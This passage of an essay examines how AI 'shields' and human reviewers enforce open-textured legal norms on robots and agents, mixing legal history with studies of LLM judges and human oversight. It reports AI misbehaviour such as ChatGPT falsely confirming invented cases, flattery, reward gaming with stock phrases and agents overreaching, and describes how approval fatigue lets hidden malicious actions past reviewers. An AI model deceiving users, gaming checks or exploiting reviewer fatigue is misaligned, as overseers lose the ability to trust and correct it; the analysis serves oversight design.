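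Most of these models were small and had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Current models handle negatives far better and would probably score much higher on this test. But a stronger model would not help when people disagree. If 16 people out of 30 call something a vehicle and 14 do not, a model that returns "vehicle" matches the majority but omits the most useful information, which is that the word is open.

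A company would normally fix the wording of its shield's question, which removes one source of variation. But it could first try several wordings and keep the one that lets its robots in, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". The council could prevent this only by choosing the wording or testing alternatives itself.

### Agreement with judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges from an earlier experiment. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. Different versions varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students who had taken the same test resembled GPT-4o.

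Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was the worse judge. They call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, in a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Schauer would want a shield to behave more like GPT-4o, since he does not trust officials to invent exceptions. Which behaviour is better depends on the norm. Sympathy for the customer should not let a robot break a clear ban, but a standard such as "due care" requires attention to the particular people involved. The experiment covered one case and one model from 2024, so it cannot show how current models treat standards.

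### Five judges and fifty-six rules

Two companies could apply the same bylaw using different models and reach different results. He et al. measured how often models disagree in this way. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%.

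They measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges giving each verdict. D is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues then told all five models to interpret the rules by the same method, trying twelve methods from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no method, though some methods barely helped with some rules. Without instructions, all five models tended towards broad readings, so a council that wants a narrow reading would have to ask for one.

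In another test, one model judged conversations under all twelve methods, while another revised each of five rules until the methods gave similar verdicts. For example, the second model changed "must minimize overall threats to humanity" to "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. It also fell sharply for the other four rules, on conversations that the models had not used for the rewriting.

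A rewritten rule may be clearer because it requires less. When "must discourage and oppose torture" became "must not promote or condone" it, entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version but does nothing to discourage torture. He et al. recognize that meanings can shift in this way, although their discussion of this rule swaps the old and new wordings. They selected revisions in which most of their seven human reviewers saw no substantial change. A council could similarly get models to agree by replacing "use due care" with "do not hit anyone", but a robot that terrified pedestrians without touching them would comply with the new rule.

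He and colleagues did not test whether giving the models decided cases would reduce disagreement. It probably would, since precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in Posner and Saran's experiment. A shield's designers could easily test this by adding the moped and tricycle cases to the prompt, with the reasons for each result.

### Can an optimizer respond to a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no improvement in today's language models would make them fit for this work. Sarma separates rules, which someone can list in advance, from norms such as "do not assert without evidential warrant", which also apply in situations nobody foresaw. On this view, a model trained on human feedback can follow rules, but norms cannot govern it. The argument has three steps:

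1. A system that responds to norms must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away, and must be able to stop at such a boundary whatever it would gain by continuing.
2. Training on human feedback compresses everything the raters value into one score. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can earn 101, the model will sacrifice accuracy.
3. The trained model always continues towards a high-scoring output. A refusal is just another output, which the model produces when refusing scores best.

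Sarma concludes that flattery, invented citations and successful jailbreaks are permanent features of such models. One example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing non-existent cases from ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT to verify the cases, and it confidently replied that they were real.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. The single score is used in training, and a finished model does not calculate it for each possible answer. It generates text using whatever mechanisms training produced, and one of these could work as a fixed boundary. Natural selection also shaped people by a single quantity, reproductive success, and nobody infers that people cannot respond to norms. Sarma replies that optimization does not fully determine what people do. But whether it fully determines what a trained model does is the question at issue, and the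 training method alone cannot answer it. Sarma also holds that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity to respond to norms, but never that it has this capacity, so no experiment could count in a model's favour.

Sarma's treatment of strict rankings is also unconvincing. A designer might rank legality above speed, so that the robot considers speed only among lawful actions. Sarma objects that the designer must decide when the first goal is satisfied enough to move on to the second, and that this threshold reveals a trade-off between the two. A plain prohibition has no such threshold, because the shield removes every action that would take the robot into the park, however much faster that action would be. A shield that tolerates a small risk of entry does have a threshold, but people set it and the robot's reward cannot change it.

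Sarma describes external filters as management of an instrument, and says the same of GRACE, a 2026 proposal that separates normative reasoning from the optimizing part of a system. The description fits shields but is no objection to using them. A pedestrian cares whether the verdicts stay correct in unforeseen cases and under pressure, which people can test. A tester could keep the facts the same and add that the customer is important and the delivery is late. If the verdict changes, the model has given up the boundary for other goals, as Sarma predicts. This risk is also a good reason not to use one model as both the agent and its judge, because an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other.

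Li argues that the limit comes from the task rather than the machine, because a decision is a judgment only if whoever makes it bears personal responsibility for it. This objection is about who decides, so better verdicts would not answer it.

### Checking that nothing is missing

Heydari and Leowald propose a hybrid that leaves the weighing to judgment but checks the form of the argument. A language model writes the argument in a formal language, and a small separate program, the kernel, accepts or rejects it. They apply this to the US Supreme Court's five-factor test for whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The factors include whether the activity is economic and whether its link to commerce is too remote. The model must mark each factor as "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The kernel rejects an argument that skips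 a factor, takes the factors in the wrong order or contradicts itself, but it does not check whether the activity is economic.

For the strike on the railway station, the required entries could be the military advantage and the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. The check would reject an argument that covered the twelve people in the ticket hall but ignored the homes next door. It would accept one that listed everything and concluded that twelve deaths matter little, but it is still useful because commanders and software do leave things out. A kernel could also have the model judge the strike again with a greater military advantage, and reject the argument if that change alone turned the verdict from lawful to unlawful.

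Even checks of form can settle open questions of law. In Heydari and Leowald's example, the kernel enforces a rule that the other factors cannot rescue a regulation if the activity is not economic. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court did not adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. Whoever writes the kernel would be deciding a point the Court left open, and a lawyer reviewing the output might mistake that decision for a rule of logic.

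Heydari and Leowald also want to train models by rewarding only arguments that the kernel certifies, which they say makes the reward impossible to game. Their claim is reasonable for calculating a filing deadline, provided the formal rules are right. But the kernel certifies only the form of a balancing argument, so a model could earn the reward by filling every justification with stock phrases. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

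### What the shield can still promise

A shield that plans ahead has to classify situations before they occur, so that it can brake in time. Decided cases make this possible, because a program can use them to classify each state in the shield's environment model as forbidden, permitted or open. If the shield treats open states as forbidden, the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues still applies, as long as the factors are correct and the environment behaves as the model allows. However, the shield would then keep the ambulance out until a court had decided a case involving one.

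The designers could query a language model about every state beforehand and store the verdicts. The water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues studied had only 602 states, so this could take little computation. The proof would hold for the stored verdicts, but these would amount to a model-written rule that no council had passed. If the shield instead queries the model at the gate, the verdict can take account of the ice and the crowd. The shield then also has to query the model about the robot's possible next positions and get the verdicts while the robot can still stop.

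| Method | What the shield can guarantee | Who makes the open choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decided cases | No action that the recorded rulings forbid, if the factors are correct | Courts, and whoever lists the factors and decides which are present |
| Language model | No action that this model, with this prompt, judged unlawful | The model's developer, and whoever writes the prompt and describes the scene |
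| Language model with a kernel | No action without a complete argument in the required form | The same people, and whoever writes the kernel's checks |

A designer could combine the methods by applying decided cases where they resolve the question and using a model only for the rest. The shield should then store the model's verdicts separately from the courts' rulings. If it treated the model's verdicts as precedents, one doubtful verdict about a robot lawnmower would bind the shield in every similar case, even though no court had considered the question.

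## Historical attempts to forbid the interpretation of law

Whichever method a shield uses, someone still has to decide what an open term means in a new case. Several governments tried to take that decision away from judges and scholars. In 533, the Roman emperor Justinian banned commentaries on his main law book and told judges to bring their doubts to him. A French law of 1790 required judges to refer doubts to the legislature, and Prussia's code of 1794 required them to refer doubts to a commission. All three governments later told judges to settle doubtful cases themselves, Justinian after ten years, France after fourteen and Prussia after four.

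### The man with the iron ring

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that on some subjects no general statement is right every time. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. When it is, a judge should decide as the lawmakers would have decided if they had been there. Aristotle called this correction *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity, and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit a stone.

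In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle imagines a law that punishes wounding someone with iron, and a man who hits somebody while wearing an iron ring. The man is guilty under the written law, but Aristotle thinks he has not really committed that crime. A lifetime would be too short for the lawmakers to list all the kinds and sizes of iron object they had in mind. The ring is certainly iron, so the case lies outside Hart's penumbra, but applying the plain words gives the wrong result, as it does for Fuller's sleeping passenger.

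Elsewhere in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also gives good reasons for limiting judges. He wants laws to settle as much as possible in advance, because a few wise lawmakers are easier to find than many wise judges, and lawmakers have time to think. Judges decide cases about particular people, so friendship, hatred or self-interest may sway them. Equity depends on trusting the person who applies it, and the governments that restricted interpretation did not trust their judges or scholars.

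### Justinian's commentators

Justinian gave the force of law to the Digest, a collection of extracts from earlier Roman jurists. He worried that jurists would write conflicting commentaries on it, as they had on the praetor's edict, a short statement of the remedies that Roman magistrates offered. In his view, the many commentaries on the edict had thrown almost the whole of Roman law into confusion.

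The decree that brought Justinian's Digest into force forbade lawyers, then or later, to write commentaries on it. They could translate it into Greek word for word and add short notes on the contents of its titles. Anyone who did more was guilty of forgery, and their books were to be destroyed. If a judge found a passage ambiguous, he had to refer it to the emperor, who alone could make and interpret laws. *For the Mouth of the Emperor Hath Spoken It* describes how Justinian also forbade people to compare the Digest with the older writings behind it. If a town banned comparing a shield's code with the bylaw it was translated from, it would lose its best way of finding translation errors.

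Lawyers wrote long commentaries on the Digest anyway, some very soon after it appeared, and historians disagree about what this shows about the ban. In *The Reception of Justinian's Prohibition of Commentaries*, Wallinga (2012) defends the legal historian H. J. Scheltema's theory that Justinian had banned only commentaries written into the same manuscript as the law. Scribes copied every book by hand, so a reader could easily mistake a lawyer's note for part of the text.

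Wallinga points out that the ban appears among instructions for copyists, just before a ban on abbreviations. The empire needed at least 70 to 90 copies quickly, and Justinian left the work to private copyists he could not supervise. The same decree barred lawyers from citing any other law books in court, so a commentary in a separate volume could do little harm in court. In the decree, Justinian even invited readers to look for subtle reasons why seemingly conflicting passages did not conflict, which is close to asking for a commentary.

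Falcone (2014), in *The Prohibition of Commentaries to the Digest and the Antecessorial Literature*, gives more weight to Justinian's stated reason for the ban, to prevent conflicting interpretations. On this view, the ban covered only the Digest because its extracts were full of old disputes that could easily start again, whereas Justinian's Code consisted of imperial rulings that left less to argue about. This explains why Justinian did not repeat the ban when he issued the second edition of the Code, although a copyist could have mixed notes into that text just as easily. Scheltema's theory does not explain this, as Wallinga admits. But if the ban had this broader purpose, it is stranger that well-known law teachers ignored it.

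Scheltema's reading seems to explain the surviving commentaries better, while Falcone's seems to explain the ban's scope better. Under either reading, the ban did not stop lawyers from interpreting the Digest. Later lawyers disagreed about what it prohibited. In the thirteenth century, Accursius took it to forbid commentaries that added new law, but not explanations of the existing law. In the sixteenth, Andrea Alciato thought it did forbid explanations, but remarked that everybody ignored the ban and that universities licensed each new doctor of law to write them.

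Referral to the emperor ended much sooner. In 543, Justinian issued Novel 125, a law ordering judges to stop sending him questions mid-case and to decide as they thought right and lawful. He complained that the referrals were dragging out lawsuits.

### Nineteen thousand sections

Frederick the Great of Prussia wanted a code so clear that people would hardly need lawyers. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the code, he ordered his minister von Carmer in 1780 to produce one in German that an ordinary subject could understand. The code came into force in 1794, after Frederick's death. Hellwege (2012), in *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten (ALR)*, counts it among the first modern European codifications, along with the French code of 1804 and the Austrian code of 1811.

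The Prussian code, whose drafters tried to provide for situations one by one, had more than 19,000 sections. The French code, which covered only private law, had 2,281 articles. One section of the Prussian code required a healthy mother to breastfeed her child. The next let the father decide for how long, and another made him defer to experts if his decision would damage the mother's or the child's health. These rules are unusually detailed, but they still depend on the word "healthy", and the drafters had to leave the hard cases to experts.

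Section 46 allowed judges to give a law only the meaning that was clear from its words and context, or from its nearest undoubted purpose. This limited interpretation tightly but did not ban it completely. Under the sections that follow, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, a judge who doubted what a law meant had to put the question to the law commission without naming the parties, and then base his judgment on its answer. The parties kept their usual rights of appeal.

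If no law covered the case, the judge had to decide it himself, using the code's general principles and its provisions on similar cases, and report the gap to the chief of justice. Judges therefore had more freedom when no law applied than when a law was unclear. A judge could avoid a referral by finding that no law applied or that the law's meaning was clear.

Keeping the parties' names from the commission was a sensible precaution, because it made it harder for officials to favour a friend while pretending to explain a law. But the lawsuit still had to wait for the commission's answer. In 1798, the king abolished these referrals, and judges had to resolve unclear provisions themselves.

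### Asking the legislature

The French revolutionaries distrusted judges for political reasons. Before 1789, the regional high courts, called *parlements*, had obstructed royal reforms and issued general rulings that worked much like legislation. A law of August 1790 prohibited such rulings and required courts to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary "to interpret a law or to make a new one". Lawyers call this procedure the *référé législatif*.

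Adrien Duport, one of the leading reformers, described a judgment as a syllogism that drew its conclusion from the facts and the law. Belleau (1997), in *Pouvoir judiciaire et codification*, reports that lawyers of the time expected no trouble in classifying the facts. In shield terms, they assumed that the predicates in each case would already be labelled. On that assumption, only a badly written law could cause doubt, and its writers could correct it.

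According to Dauchy (2014), in *Le juge, bouche de la loi*, the deputies who were practising lawyers feared that trials would stall and that the legislature would receive too many questions to write the promised codes. To reduce this risk, the deputies set up the Tribunal de cassation later in 1790. It could quash a judgment that directly contradicted the text of a law, but it could not decide the dispute itself, and it also had to ask the legislature whenever the text needed explaining.

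The courts sent the legislature's Committee of Legislation many questions, from requests for information to formal referrals. The committee answered that only the full assembly could interpret laws, but then gave non-binding advice, which inexperienced judges relied on heavily. Committee members soon complained that the courts were being passive, and urged judges to absorb the spirit of the law and do their jobs.

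Answering even one formal question could take a lot of work. In the late 1790s, the deputy Jean-Ignace Jacqueminot reported for a special commission on a question from the Tribunal de cassation about the meaning and effects of a law. The *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot* is 39 pages long. After the constitution of 1795, the Tribunal ruled that courts could ask the legislature only about general matters, not about how an existing law applied to the case before them. A judge who suspended a trial to wait for an answer denied the parties justice. The ban on interpretation had therefore begun to break down well before the Civil Code reversed it.

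Scholars still dispute how strict the ban originally was, partly because the word "interpret" was ambiguous. Belleau explains that earlier French lawyers used it mainly for general rulings on what a law meant. When a judge worked out the meaning in a single case, they called that "applying" the law. The historians Bloch and Hilaire conclude that most members of the committee accepted that judges would do this. Jean-Louis Halpérin finds the assembly's position less clear, and some lawyers believed that Robespierre wanted to forbid interpretation even in individual cases. A local official in Dijon took the ban literally and told the court there that judges should allow themselves no interpretation at all.

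The same doubt applies to the slogan of the period, Montesquieu's remark that judges are only the mouth that pronounces the words of the law. Dauchy argues that the revolutionaries read too much into it, because Montesquieu was writing about England and never meant to deny that judges interpret. But in the same sentence Montesquieu called judges inanimate beings who can moderate neither the force of the law nor its rigour. So even if he accepted that judges interpret the law, he left them little room for Aristotle's equity.

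### A duty to decide

Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804 reversed the rule of 1790. It allows a judge to be prosecuted for denial of justice if he refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Article 5 kept the old ban on general rulings. A judge therefore had to interpret the law for the parties in front of him, but could not make his interpretation binding on anyone else.

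Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the code's four drafters, defended this arrangement by arguing that legislators have limited foresight while nature is infinite. When the code did not cover a case, he wanted judges to follow settled custom, an unbroken line of similar decisions or an accepted maxim. For a wholly new situation, he wanted them to return to the principles of natural law. He also thought that a judge could disobey the legislator by mechanically following the letter of a law to a result that defeated its spirit.

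Portalis objected to referral even if the legislature had time for it. He compared it to the rescripts of the Roman emperors, which were answers to questions about particular disputes, and thought legislating this way would compromise the wisdom of the laws. He conceded that a judge may also decide arbitrarily, but a higher court can reverse the judge and the state can prosecute him, while nobody can do either to a legislature. The Prussian practice of withholding names addresses part of the complaint about rescripts, but it does not make the body that answers more accountable.

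Many of the judges themselves wanted to keep the restrictions. The government had sent the draft code to the courts for comment, and the appeal court at Lyon replied that a judge should be a slave of the law. The court wanted to keep referral to the legislature, and predicted that it would rarely be used because the code would cover all known law. Belleau thinks the judges were still frightened after years of surveillance and the Terror, and hoped a precise code would protect them. The judges got the drafters to cut the introductory part of the code from 39 articles to six, but the duty to decide remained.

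The court at Rouen proposed a more practical system, in which courts would decide unforeseen cases at once and government officials would send every judgment based on equity or interpretation to the justice minister. If the judgments diverged, the minister would have to propose a law to settle the point. The legislature would thus keep control over the general rule without making the parties wait for a new law.

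One last form of referral remained, for cases in which lower courts repeatedly defied the Tribunal de cassation (later the Cour de cassation). Rieg (1979), in *Judicial Interpretation of Written Rules*, writes that the system had failed and that France abandoned it in 1837. After that, once the Cour de cassation had quashed two judgments in the same case on the same ground, the next court had to accept its view of the law.

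### The same problems in software

A shield would remove one of the main reasons for these bans, which was inconsistent interpretation. Justinian complained about jurists who contradicted each other, and the court at Lyon asked why chambers of the same *parlement* had decided the same points differently. A thousand robots running the same program will reach the same verdict if they receive the same inputs, and personal dislike will not affect how they apply the word "vehicle". Their verdicts may still differ if their cameras produce different inputs or if two companies write different programs.

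Consistency does not help with cases that nobody foresaw. A shield that enforced the law on iron would treat every man with a ring the same way. A judge can at least notice that something is wrong, but a shield cannot unless its designers built in a way to detect unusual cases.

If they do build one in, the doubtful cases have to be referred somewhere, and the queue could be much longer than the one the French deputies feared. If 1,000 robots each referred one case a day and an official needed ten minutes per case, one day's cases would take about 167 hours. Unlike eighteenth-century courts, software can send a single answer to every robot within minutes, which shortens the queue if the same question keeps coming up, but not if each case is new. A robot or a weapon may also have only seconds to wait for a human reviewer.

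Interpretation is hardest to eliminate when it goes by another name. French courts traditionally hold that a judge may interpret a text only if it is unclear, but as Rieg points out, the judge also decides whether it is clear. One provision let courts legitimate a child if marriage between the parents was "impossible". In 1976, a Paris court held that marriage could be impossible even when a parent simply refused to marry. Calling the word clear and applying its ordinary meaning would also have been a choice.

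Programmers also make interpretive choices, but they usually call them implementation or configuration. If a council forbade its contractors to interpret the bylaw, they might make such choices and still sincerely believe they had obeyed. Article 5 allowed a French judge to settle one dispute after hearing both sides, but not to settle all the others in advance. A contractor who sets Vehicle(robot) to true does what Article 5 prohibited, and does it without a hearing.

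## Doubtful cases: asking a person or deciding in advance

A shield that can only permit or block an action has to guess in doubtful cases. If it can also refer cases, it can pass the doubtful ones to a person with authority to decide. The delivery robot would stop at the gate, refer the case to a council official and wait for the answer. The designers must then decide how much doubt justifies a referral.

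### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the council puts the cost of a wrong permission at 100 and the cost of a wrong block at 10. A referral costs 2, because it takes an official's time and delays the groceries. If p is the probability that the action is unlawful, the expected costs are:

permit = 100p

block = 10(1 − p)

refer = 2

Referring has a lower expected loss than permitting when p is above 0.02, and than blocking when p is below 0.8. The shield should therefore permit an action when p is below 0.02, block it when p is above 0.8, and refer it otherwise. Without the option to refer, the shield would have to block whenever p was above 1/11, or about 0.09, and many of those actions would be lawful.

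The band is this wide only if the official answers quickly and correctly. If referrals queue up and the groceries are delayed, as French lawsuits were under the *référé législatif*, a referral might cost 6 instead of 2. The band then runs only from 0.06 to 0.4. If a referral costs more than about 9.1, it is never worth making.

Mistakes shrink the band too. Suppose the official approves every lawful action but catches only a share c of the unlawful ones. A referral then costs:

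refer = 2 + 100(1 − c)p

| Share of unlawful actions the official catches | Refer when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.022 and 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.04 and 0.13 |
| Less than 22% | Never |

The upper limit falls fastest. If the official misses even one unlawful action in ten, the shield should block an action that is 50% likely to be unlawful rather than ask the official.

The meaning of p is less clear for an open-textured term. If the robot's position is uncertain, p is the chance that it is inside the park. But if nobody has decided whether the robot is a vehicle, p can only be a prediction of what a court or official would decide. A council that wants someone with authority to make that decision should have its lawyers mark the term as contested, and the shield should then refer the case whatever the value of p.

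### Health records with gaps

A shield can also ask a person about part of a case and settle the rest itself. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that divides the work this way for the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs the use of health information in the United States. The algorithm checks a formal policy against an organization's records and marks each condition as true, false or unknown. It then returns a shorter policy, called the residual, which contains only the conditions still to be checked. "Unknown" covers missing records and matters of judgment as well as future events, so it is broader than a runtime monitor's "inconclusive" verdict.

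One of their example policies lets a hospital send a patient's health information to someone only if this is true:

(RecipientIsPatientsDoctor and PurposeIsTreatment) or PatientConsented

The records show who a patient's doctors are and whether she consented, but Garg and colleagues have a person decide whether a stated purpose counts as treatment. For example, if a hospital sends Alice's medication list to Bob and gives the purpose as "test", a person decides whether "test" counts as treatment.

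- If Alice consented, the hospital complied, and nobody has to consider the purpose.
- If she did not consent and Bob is not her doctor, the hospital broke the rule, and again the purpose doesn't matter.
- If she did not consent and Bob is her doctor, the residual is PurposeIsTreatment. A person has to decide whether the test is a form of treatment.

If the records may be incomplete, a missing consent form stays in the residual as an open question. The programmer does not have to choose a default for it, unlike the park's programmer, who had to choose one for the ambulance's broken transponder. Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes, and that checking the residual against fuller records later gives the same result as checking the original policy against them.

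Garg and colleagues applied their method to all 84 HIPAA clauses on sending health information. The formal versions of these clauses contain 881 basic conditions, of which 578, or 66%, need human judgment. They estimated that modest design work, such as standardizing message formats, would let a program check 402 of those, leaving 176, or 20% of all the conditions, to people. Even then, 67 of the 84 clauses, or 80%, would still need some human judgment.

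A person would often have little left to decide. In 24 of those 67 clauses, the program could settle at least 80% of the conditions, and in another 29 at least half. In six it could settle none, though five of the six have only one condition. The share of messages that would need a person can't be calculated from these counts of clauses, because a hospital may use one clause thousands of times a day and another once a year.

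The algorithm is for auditors who check records after the event and can take a week over a hard question. Garg and colleagues note that it can run as a live monitor only for policies with no matters of judgment and no future duties. But a shield could use the same idea for messages, because it can hold a message while a person answers a question. The shield would compute the residual before the message is sent, and the person would answer "Is this test a form of treatment?" instead of "Approve this message?"

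### Vendors, limits and fairness

Koch offers criteria for choosing which requirements to check at runtime. The facts must be observable before the action, the rule must be determinate enough to apply with little social or ethical judgment, and the matter must be urgent because the harm would be hard to undo. The check should also leave a clear record, and each control needs a named owner who answers for it.

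The purchasing agent's list of approved vendors meets all of these criteria. The shield can look up the vendor before the agent sends an order, and money paid to a fraudster may be hard to recover. The €5,000 limit meets them too. Like the casualty cut-off values that armed forces have used, it determines who must approve an action, not whether the action is right. The shield has to add up related orders, or the agent could get around the limit by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two of €4,500.

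A requirement to rank suppliers "fairly" is not determinate, since people have to argue about what fairness requires. It is also less urgent, because auditors can review a quarter's rankings and the company can correct them.

The criteria conflict in the hardest cases. A strike on the railway station is urgent and irreversible, so someone must check it beforehand, but "excessive" is not determinate. Koch's default is to escalate ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. Escalation helps only if the person has time to consider the case and does so.

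### How well people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human review in a coding agent. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

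If council officials had the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the council's shield should never refer anything to them. But the testers were not protecting their own code, and an official with ten questions a day would probably do much better than a tester with a hundred. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The commands were plainly dangerous, so the classifier's 89% is no evidence that it could handle a disputed legal term.

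Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated its effect using 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a daily capacity, then gets worse with each further case:

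share caught = 1 − 0.02 × (cases beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half the dangerous actions by the 50th case. When the system referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred 64% of the actions, only 42% got through, even though it permitted some dangerous actions without asking anyone. This result follows from the decline Turan assumed, and no human reviewers took part. But Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, so the assumption is reasonable.

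An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, someone hides a malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system refers 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it refers only 26% of them, the reviewer still catches it. A shield should therefore narrow its referral band as the queue grows, blocking some doubtful actions that it would have referred when the queue was shorter.

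Turan also had three language models label the 125 actions, each playing a reviewer with a different attitude. They agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. If human reviewers differ as much, an agent's chance of approval will depend heavily on who is on duty.

Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Researchers can measure it by asking people for a judgment, showing them wrong advice and counting how often they abandon a correct answer, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in a study of pathologists. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted similar switches to wrong advice at the US Military Academy and among the general public, and found rates below 10% in both groups, far better than the testers' record. But these participants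 formed their own view first, whereas someone answering a referral usually sees the agent's proposal first. A shield could follow the same order as the experiment by showing the official the facts and collecting her answer before revealing the agent's proposal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. If the official can approve an action with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, they will approve too many actions.

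Evidence on time pressure is mixed. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. The medical experiments discussed in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, so the effect may depend on the task.

A reviewer cannot judge some requests however much time she has. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, it was not clear from the request what the action would do. For example, a user might approve a short command without seeing the setup script it runs. With a residual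 question like Garg and colleagues', the reviewer would at least know what she has to decide.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft wants to refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person, which is roughly what the band does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, rotating them between tasks, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. For the park, the last suggestion would rule out the delivery company's staff.

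### Directives written beforehand

If nobody can review an action in time, someone can decide in advance what the machine may do. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for military systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as cyber defences, or so slowly that people stop paying attention, such as undersea surveillance. Before a mission, the commander would work with lawyers and engineers through simulations that slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones. She would then sign a directive that sets out the permitted missions, the terrain and weather they assume, her goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function.

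Devitt's model for deciding in advance is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Devitt acknowledges a great deal of evidence that these directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions change quickly near the end of life and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. Devitt replies that, unlike with a patient, designers can limit what a machine does and its preferences will not change. This answers only part of the problem, because a doctor or relative can notice that the patient never imagined this illness, while a machine may not detect a situation that the people who wrote its instructions never imagined.

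The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks, such as Devitt's example of robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. A directive could cover most of the situations those robots are likely to encounter, but one defining "excessive" attacks would have to list circumstances as varied as those that led lawmakers to choose a standard.

People may also decline to decide in advance when given the chance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. A third group had a model approve some actions and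 refer the rest to them.

The share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among the people who had set rules than among the people who considered every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

Choosing "ask" was sensible, because the categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right. Yan did not establish why these participants then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who considered every action. Only 35 people set rules, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

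### When escalation fails

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) extends advance decisions to contracts between companies. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a register links each AI agent to a responsible person or organization, and contracts set the limits of the agent's authority in clauses that a program can evaluate. A checkpoint tests each action against these clauses, then allows it, denies it, escalates it to the responsible person, or forwards it to another part of the system that has authority over it.

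Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. It is fair to attribute a later trade within those limits to the investor, even if she was asleep when it happened. The comparison works well for prices because they meet Koch's criteria. For terms that don't meet them, Blycha and colleagues accept that clauses will omit things that later matter. For example, an agent could stay below its spending limit and deal only with approved companies while misleading customers about prices. Blycha and colleagues propose adding a program that compares each action with the plain-language standard, and escalating any action that satisfies the clause but seems to break the standard.

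The agent cannot suppress or bypass an escalation, and after an approval the checkpoint carries out exactly the action the person approved. The system also guards against reviewers who stop paying attention. If too many escalations arrive, it reduces the agent's authority or requires a second approver. It records each approval under a named person, so that others can trace careless approvals to that person.

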